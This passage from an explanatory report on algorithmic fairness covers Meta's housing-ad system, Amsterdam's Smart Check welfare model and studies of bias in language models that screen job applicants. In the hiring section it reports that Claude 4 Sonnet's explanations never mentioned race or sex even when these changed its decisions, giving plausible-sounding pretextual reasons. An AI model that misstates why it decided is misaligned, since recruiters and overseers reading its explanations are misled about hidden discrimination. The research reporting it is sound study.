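To test whether the extra cost was avoidable, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In the large majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

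Equal budgets for men and women do not guarantee equal reach. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $12.50 to reach 1,000 women, spending $10 on each group reaches 1,000 men and 800 women. Spending $8.89 on men and $11.11 on women reaches about 889 of each, only 22 fewer people in total. A platform could adjust the split this way during the campaign, and an advertiser would find this method much easier to understand than a learned controller. The auditors reported reach and cost for this comparison, so it does not show that split campaigns would meet the settlement's limits on variance.

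Housing advertisers cannot split their budgets this way themselves, because Meta does not let them target ads by sex or race, and they seldom know the race of their audience. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for them and estimate race as it does for the VRS. But Meta would then have to assign each person to a racial group before choosing which campaign they could see. This would use race more explicitly than the VRS does and would be harder to reconcile with the ban on disparate treatment. The auditors present the method as evidence that better designs exist, not as a finished solution.

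### After June 2026

The settlement gave the court authority over Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket from November 2025 shows no earlier termination. There is no sign that the court extended the agreement, so Meta's obligations under it have probably ended, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it still uses the VRS.

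If it does, it no longer has to meet the targets or submit to outside review. Researchers could still run paired ads, because they need only an ordinary advertiser's account. But the test works only while declaring an ad as housing turns the system on.

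## Amsterdam's corrected welfare model in a live pilot

Amsterdam corrected its welfare model only once, before using it, whereas Meta's controller kept adjusting the delivery of ads while they ran. The model, called Smart Check, scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that officials should investigate. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. A corrected version removed most of that gap on past applications, but the bias reversed in a live pilot in 2023, and the city gave up the project.

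### How Smart Check scored an application

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that, by the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that it would conduct fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find a real problem.

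Amsterdam had reason to be careful. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm that gave higher risk scores to childcare benefit claimants without Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, and many fell into debt or lost their homes. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Galdón-Clavell notes that in 2020 a court in The Hague had found SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights.

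Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so an official can see what raised a score. For example, if an applicant's assets add 0.5, their earlier benefits subtract 0.3 and their addresses add 0.2, the total is 0.4, which the model converts to a score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so this applicant would face a check. Without the contribution from the addresses, the score would be 0.55 and the applicant would not be flagged. An official can see these contributions but cannot tell from the model whether the number of addresses is a proxy for being a migrant.

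After an application was flagged, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the decision, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model. The training data left out applications that caseworkers had approved without investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

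### Choosing the false positive share

The city decided to equalise the *false positive share*, the proportion of everyone in a group who were flagged even though their applications did not need investigating. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so groups should bear that burden equally. They rejected the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, because they thought it measured the efficiency of the predictions more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

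Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but against Dutch applicants on the last, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken.

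The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports defines the two separately but refers to false positive *rates* when comparing the model with caseworkers on the city's chosen measure. The difference matters when base rates differ, because the share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that did not need investigating. That proportion is 13.70/25.86, or 53%, for Dutch applicants and 17.68/43.88, or 40%, for non-Dutch applicants, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%.

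The true positive rates follow too, at 44% and 59%. Putting these numbers into Chouldechova's identity, from the section on COMPAS, gives

Dutch: 0.470/0.530 × 0.396/0.604 × 0.444 = 0.26

Non-Dutch: 0.597/0.403 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.592 = 0.44

These match the false positive rates in the table, which shows only that the published figures are consistent with one another. The identity is more useful for breaking down the gap between the groups. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants is 1.70 times the rate for Dutch applicants. The base rates contribute a factor of 1.67, the true positive rates 1.33 and the predictive values 0.76. The pattern is much like that in Broward County, and here too the base rates are only what officials recorded.

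Lighthouse Reports does not say which of its three datasets (the training and test data, past applications and the pilot) these figures describe. They probably come from the training and test data, where more than half the cases were investigation-worthy, because base rates of 47% and 60% would be implausibly high among ordinary applicants. Calculating a false positive rate also requires outcomes for people who were not flagged, and in the test on past applications experts rechecked only the flagged ones. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that 17.7% is 1.29 times 13.7%, which is close to the 30% gap that Lighthouse Reports gives for the past applications.

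If both groups had equal false positive shares, honest applicants would still face unequal risks of being flagged. With these base rates, a share of 15% in both groups means flagging 28% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 38% of the non-Dutch ones. This is an odd result for a measure chosen to protect people from needless investigation. The share does have a practical advantage, because a city can calculate it by investigating only the people it flags. To calculate the false positive rate, the city must also investigate a sample of the others.

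### Reweighting the training data

In May 2022, Amsterdam ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged. This had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

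The city tried to correct only the bias by nationality. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and less to those who had not, and did the reverse for non-Western applicants. In the usual version of this method, the weight for each combination of group and label is the number of people expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If the training data contain 100 people from each group, and half of all 200 needed investigation, the expected number is 50 for each combination.

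| | Needed investigation | Did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 people, weight 1.25 | 60 people, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 60 people, weight 0.83 | 40 people, weight 1.25 |

After weighting, every cell counts as 50 people. Suppose that 20 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants have several recorded addresses, and that within each group, having several addresses is unrelated to needing investigation. In the unweighted data, 55% of people with several addresses needed investigation, compared with 47% of the rest, so a model would learn to associate extra addresses with needing investigation. In the weighted data, both figures are 50%, so the model would no longer learn this association. A feature that distinguishes applications that needed investigation from those that didn't within each group would still be useful for prediction.

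Whether this is the right correction depends on why the labels differed. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants, the weights remove some of that prejudice from the data. If migrants really did make more errors, perhaps because the forms are in Dutch, the weights discard some true information. Either way, the weights change the training data without limiting what the trained model does. The reductions method or a Seldonian test would at least have checked the finished model's false positive share against a limit.

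The correction seemed to work on the past applications. The false positive shares became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened after the correction. The city hadn't looked at parenthood, and Lighthouse Reports found this gap later.

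### Whether closing one gap must widen another

The correction also widened the gap in false discovery rates. Under the theorem, an imperfect model cannot close every gap completely when base rates differ, but it may still narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports is therefore mistaken to describe the wider gap as mathematically guaranteed and to write that, when base rates differ, reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

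The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants at random.

| Gap between the groups (percentage points) | First model | After cancelling a fifth of non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| True positive rate | 14.8 | 3.0 |
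| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Four of the five gaps shrink and the fifth does not change. This shows that the trade-off was avoidable, although no city should use this approach, since it would miss more errors and treat people differently because of their nationality.

The measures that the city was choosing between don't conflict with each other. The false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. If a model flags 40% of each group and 35% of those flags are wrong, the false positive share is 14% in both groups, whatever their base rates. If the base rates differ, the false positive rate or the true positive rate must then differ too. The wider gap in Amsterdam therefore resulted from this particular correction, and the city could have looked for a better one.

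### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists it as April to July. The table shows which group had more members wrongly flagged or investigated at each stage.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| First model, past applications | non-Dutch, by 30% | men, by 14% |
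| Corrected model, past applications | about equal | men |
| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions on the same applications, and any comparison of the model with caseworkers has to rely on earlier records. Lighthouse Reports also depended on the city for its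 data. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The officials could not reproduce all of their own earlier results.

According to both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

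### Why the correction did not last

The rise in investigations can be explained by the training data, in which half the cases needed investigation. A model trained on such data gives scores that are far too high when few cases need it. Suppose 7% of real applicants need investigation and the features otherwise behave as they did in training. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to a real probability of about 9%, and a real probability of 56% corresponds to a score of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

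The threshold explains the reversed bias less well. The applications from 2021 and 2022 were also ordinary, so if unrepresentative training data alone had caused the bias, it should have appeared when the city tested the corrected model on them. Either something changed between the test and the pilot, or one of the two measurements was inaccurate.

The applicants may have changed, since the test applications date from the Covid-19 pandemic, when different people probably applied for welfare than in the summer of 2023. A correction fitted to one mix of applicants is not guaranteed to work for another, and even the Seldonian algorithms have this problem. Nobody has published a comparison of the two sets of applicants, so this remains a guess.

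Chance could also explain much of the gap between men and women. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, which matches the reported relative difference of 22%. The z statistic, calculated as in the section on pymetrics, would then be 1.3, well below the usual significance cut-off of 1.96. If the shares were 24.4% and 20%, it would be 2.1, just above the cut-off. The published accounts don't give the shares, which would need to be fairly high for the gap to be convincing. The same uncertainty applies to the encouraging result before the pilot, when the gap by nationality seemed to vanish.

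Biased labels may be the most troubling explanation, because they would make every row of the table unreliable. The labels depend on officials, who decide whether each flag was a mistake. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have made a real error. If investigators also wrongly find fault with 10 of the other non-Dutch applicants, the records will show 60 false positives among the Dutch and 50 among the non-Dutch, so prejudice against migrants will look like bias against Dutch people. The caseworkers' own record and the pilot both show more mistakes about Dutch applicants and women, and in both cases investigators were judging live applications. The experts who rechecked the old applications knew their answers would have no consequences. Biased labels would fit this pattern rather well, but nobody has tested the explanation. An inexpensive test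 would have two officials independently judge the same applications, without seeing the applicant's name or nationality, and count how often they disagree.

The correction may have overshot for nationality, since the bias later shifted in the direction the weights pushed. It is less clear why the weights would have turned a bias against men into one against women, because the city had not weighted the data by sex.

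### Whether a city should score applicants at all

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check from the start, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth and to the use of so much personal data, and it argued that the effort was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including age, and went ahead.

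Arithmetic supports the objection about proportion. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones. But the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could later leave people in debt, and these mistakes are presumably more common than fraud. The rarity of fraud also causes the same problem for caseworkers who look for it.

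Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also recommended stopping, a few weeks before the alderman did. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was needed. He had warned earlier that correcting for migration background would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The more basic objection was that a government should not judge people by how others behaved in the past, a problem that no choice of fairness measure can resolve. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits and don't claim them.

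Amnesty International also opposes using AI for such decisions, according to the Pulitzer Center. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government algorithms, would allow it under strict conditions.

Opinions inside the city differed. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that ending the project meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

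Berkers has a point, since the pilot did not show that Smart Check was more biased than the caseworkers. But the city had justified the model by promising more equal treatment and fewer investigations, and after the pilot it could demonstrate neither. People who depend on welfare can't opt out of an experiment, so it seems right that the city should have to show the benefit before continuing. For the same reason, it is hard to excuse the city for having several times postponed the report it promised on human bias in the welfare process.

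Amsterdam found most of its model's problems itself while it could still stop the project, whereas outsiders had to find the bias in Rotterdam's model. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored people already on welfare and investigated those with the highest scores, as *rotterdam risk score* describes. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, says the inputs included fluency in Dutch and clothing. Using the training data and the model file, Lighthouse Reports found the model biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

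### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies systems like Smart Check as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes a nearly identical example, in which a system that flags benefit applications for further investigation is high-risk even if an official makes the final decision, because a flag can delay or block a payment.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, the obligations for this category do not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities use before then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, or must comply sooner if their design changes significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of these had appeared by October 2026.

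Once the rules apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to use training and test data that meet quality criteria. They will also have to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The amended act also lets developers and users process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not suffice. They must protect the data, delete them afterwards and not pass them to anyone else. Lighthouse Reports' arrangement with Amsterdam, in which officials ran the tests and released only totals, looks compatible with the ban on passing data on.

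Amsterdam had already done much of this voluntarily, including bias tests and a human rights assessment. The data quality requirement might have made the most difference, because it gives a regulator grounds to question a model trained only on applications that someone had already found suspicious. The act does not specify which fairness measure a city should use or how large a gap it may leave.

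## Language models that judge applicants

Amsterdam built its welfare model for one task, using 15 chosen features and about 3,400 past investigations. An employer can skip that work by asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which applicants to interview. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then to follow instructions. In most recent tests, the models slightly favoured women and Black applicants for interviews. Other tests found the opposite, and the result depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the kind of decision.

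### A policy without training data

An employer that uses a language model without training it further cannot reweight training examples or impose a constraint during training, so most of the methods in earlier sections are unavailable. The model also has no fixed list of features. Amsterdam's model could not use an applicant's hobbies because nobody had entered them, but a language model takes the whole résumé as input, and anything in it may affect the answer.

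The answer also depends on the prompt, the text the employer gives the model, which usually includes instructions, a job description and a résumé. Each new set of instructions in effect creates a new decision policy, so the findings from an audit of one may not hold for another.

Some kinds of testing are easier with language models, though, because an auditor can put the same question to a model thousands of times and change one detail. This suits the simple counterfactual test, which changes only an applicant's apparent group and requires no record of who would have done the job well.

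### How a counterfactual test works

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) includes an example prompt about a 30-year-old white female accountant. She has an excellent academic record, a few years at a small firm and glowing references, but would need a lot of training. The prompt ends with the question of whether the firm should offer her the job. To test for discrimination, an auditor changes "white female" to "Black male", adjusts the pronouns and leaves the rest alone. A subtler version uses a name, such as Jalen Washington, to suggest the applicant's race and sex without stating them.

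Auditors test many pairs of applicants because one pair proves little. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created 24,024 pairs for about 6,000 real US job adverts. The two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

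Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in b = 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in c = 443 pairs:

gap = (b − c)/n = (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 509²/1,396 ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

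Gao and colleagues point out that this gap is larger than the 1.6 points in a large field experiment with real employers. The comparison makes the model look worse than it was, because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants and the impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore about 0.98. In an older field experiment, employers called back so few people that a gap of 3.2 points meant white applicants got 50% more callbacks. Small gaps matter more when a model is selective. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, accepted about 25% of applicants and favoured women by 5.8 points, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

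A model can also have an average gap near zero and still make many arbitrary decisions. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b favoured Black applicants by only 0.16 points, but it gave the two members of a pair different answers 2,803 times. It accepted only 13% of applicants, so nearly half of those it accepted had an otherwise identical counterpart whom it rejected. These reversals favoured each race almost equally often, but they are hard to reconcile with treating similar people similarly. Some may be random variation, which an auditor could measure by submitting the same profile twice.

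### Seventy hypothetical decisions

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to find discrimination before anyone relied on language models for important decisions. They used a language model to generate decisions and write a prompt for each, then kept 70 of the 96 results, including job offers, mortgages, parole and organ transplants. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 assigned to "yes".

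When nearly everyone gets a yes, a preference may make little difference to the probabilities, so the discrimination score uses log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. The score is a group's log odds minus those of a 60-year-old white man. If his probability is 50%, a score of +1 means the group's is 73%, but if his is 95%, the same score means the group's is only 98%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the effect for Black names was no longer statistically significant. The direction of the effects stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the prompts as bullet points or added typing errors. Emotional language made the effects larger.

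A few extra sentences in the prompt removed most of the discrimination. One successful addition said discrimination was illegal. Another said the personal details were there only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if they had been removed. With either addition, the average score fell to about 0.15, which would raise a probability of 50% to 54%. The new answers had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so the model had not simply started giving everyone the same answer. But the cases were invented, so nobody can say whether the decisions were good. Tamkin and colleagues did not think success on their test was enough to justify using a model for high-stakes decisions.

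The researchers could only guess why the model favoured these groups. The people who rated its answers during training may have favoured them too, or the model may have overgeneralised from training meant to counter racism and sexism.

### What happens when the prompt describes a company

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions against discrimination still work in more realistic prompts. They changed the names and pronouns in 111 information technology résumés and included one of four such instructions in every prompt. One, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, also forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

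With simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps between groups to at most about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Women also had an advantage over men, usually a smaller one.

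The gap remained when the researchers deleted the passages on Meta's page that praised diversity. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Part of the increase in Mistral's gap from 2 to 11 points is probably a ceiling effect, the same problem that led Tamkin and colleagues to use log odds. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the simple prompt, which left little room for a gap, but only 40% with the realistic one. In log odds, the gap grew from roughly 0.18 to 0.46. The company description therefore seems to have made the model more biased, but by less than the increase in points suggests.

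Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer could easily add such an instruction without thinking it had anything to do with race.

Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. None of the explanations mentioned either. In one case, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams despite "some format issues". It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker and gave the outdated format as one of its reasons. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

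### Editing the model's internal representation

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and sex at all. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Activations for white and Black applicants tend to differ along a particular direction. The method finds this direction and removes the difference:

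1. The researchers run the model on prompts from Tamkin and colleagues and calculate the average activation for each group.
2. They subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. They measure how far each group's average lies along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, they replace every activation v with

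v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the activation's position along u. If the average position is 6 for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants, then b is 4. The edit moves every activation to 4 along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers made this edit for race and sex in every layer. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

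The edit reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only hint of race in the résumé was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

The table shows how the edit affected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of applicants each model accepted with realistic prompts.

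| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot fully explain the rise of 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. Even closing a racial gap and a sex gap of 12 points each, entirely by accepting more people from the less favoured groups, would add only 12 points. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general. Mistral became stricter, as one would expect if the edit closed the gap mainly by accepting fewer people from the favoured groups. Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the edited models still picked the better applicants, which would matter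 more to an employer than a general knowledge score.

An employer can edit a model it has downloaded, but not one it uses through a developer's online service, because editing requires access to the model's internals.

As with other forms of blindness, a model that cannot use race after the edit can still use qualifications that are less common in one group. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, found a similar limit with simpler classifiers. He corrected the decisions that protected characteristics had changed, and the impact ratio rose substantially but stayed below the legal threshold because the features that counted as merit still correlated with group membership. A language model could therefore pass every name test and still fail the four-fifths rule with real applicants.

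### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Other studies have used different models and asked them different questions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) studied five models in a Japanese corporate setting. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an influential 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, which used embedding models to turn a job description and each résumé into lists of numbers, then ranked the résumés by how similar their numbers were to the job description's.

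| Study | Models | Task | Race favoured | Sex favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | yes or no, many kinds of decision | non-white | women |
| Karvonen and Marks | several from 2024 and 2025 | yes or no, with company description | Black, by up to 12 points | women |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | yes or no, short profile | white, by 2.1 points | men, by 1.9 points |
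| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | yes or no, short profile | Black, by up to 3.0 points, or neither | women, by up to 5.8 points, or neither |
| Keita and colleagues | five, mostly older | salary estimate | varies by model | men, by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | five | score | not tested | women |
| Wilson and Caliskan | embedding models | ranking by similarity | white, in 85% of cases | women in only 11% of cases |

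Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias after 2023. But they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, and Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured women and non-white people. Differences between developers may therefore matter as much as release date. Size may matter too, since the smaller of two Llama models from 2024 had the largest racial gap in the study, while the larger had no significant gap. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026.

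The same model can favour women on one task and men on another. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview, but when Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries, it estimated $899 more for men on average. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. One possible reason is that a salary estimate is partly a prediction about the labour market, where men earn more, whereas a hiring decision is more obviously a judgment about fairness.

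An employer cannot tell an embedding model not to discriminate, as it can a chatbot, because embedding models do not follow a conversation. They may also have had less of the training that seems to have pushed chatbots in the other direction.

The measured disparity also depends on which answers the models are allowed to give. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine models to compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose one, the selection ratio in comparisons with an Anglo applicant was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. Seven of the nine declared a tie at least 94% of the time when allowed to, and the disparity disappeared.

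A model that rates two applicants equally but must choose one may do so on a trivial basis, such as which résumé comes first or is longer. If this favours one applicant in 72 of 100 comparisons, the ratio of their selection rates is 28/72 = 0.39. Chen and Xiao call the disparity spurious, and it is poor evidence of what a model would do if it could declare a tie. But an employer with one vacancy cannot hire both applicants, and if it uses the model to break ties, those who lose are still worse off.

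Chen and Xiao also had the models score each résumé on its own. Ethnic background then changed the scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100 on average.

### What else a name changes

A distinctively Black name may also suggest something about education, income or citizenship, so a model that responds to it may be responding to class as well as race. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each group, so no single unusual name could determine their results. However, using many names does not remove the effect of class if names from one group generally suggest lower incomes.

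The male and female résumés in Keita and colleagues' main comparison also differed in how they described the applicant. Women were "empathetic", for example, while men were "decisive". The researchers therefore tested the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four models. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

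The college test has a similar problem, since Howard and Georgetown may differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students. Karvonen and Marks answer that their edit reduced the college effect even though they had derived the race direction from unrelated prompts. This is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race, but it is not conclusive, because the direction might also contain information about class.

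It may not matter much to a rejected applicant whether the model responded to race or to something the name implied about income, but it matters more for choosing a remedy. Removing names from résumés would deal with both, but only if nothing else reveals the applicant's background.

Chen and Xiao gave language models résumés that had no names and listed English as the only language. The models identified the intended ethnic background from community work, activities and interests 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. The scores they gave barely changed with the applicant's implied background, so being able to infer someone's background does not necessarily lead to discrimination.

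### When people decide with a model's advice

Employers often let a person make the final decision, which helps only if that person notices and corrects the model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two were white and two belonged to another racial group, all four with résumés of similar quality, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth therefore had to choose more candidates from one group than the other.

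Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how real embedding models ranked résumés. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | equal numbers recommended | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
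| Extreme bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and corrected only about a tenth of the extreme bias. Even those who thought the advice was poor often followed it. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made participants about 13% more likely to choose against the stereotype, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

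The experiment probably made the advice easy to follow. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by agreeing, and most were not professional recruiters. The experiment therefore does not show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate because a model recommended one. But many real decisions are also between similar candidates, and a small bias has the most influence in those cases.

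Giving recruiters more time may make their selections fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared manual searches by recruiters, automatic matching and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by sex than those from automatic matching alone, and more deliberation led to fairer results. A company that introduces AI to save time may therefore remove the deliberation that would have corrected the AI's mistakes.

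### What developers test

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. A 2026 card from Anthropic lists three evaluations under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, such as which of two people from different groups is bad at mathematics. These questions test whether the model answers that there is not enough information or picks the person who fits a stereotype.

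OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists only one bias evaluation, for "first-person fairness", which tests whether a chatbot treats its users differently, for example because of their names. When a recruiter uses a chatbot to screen résumés, the user is the recruiter, so the test does not cover the applicants.

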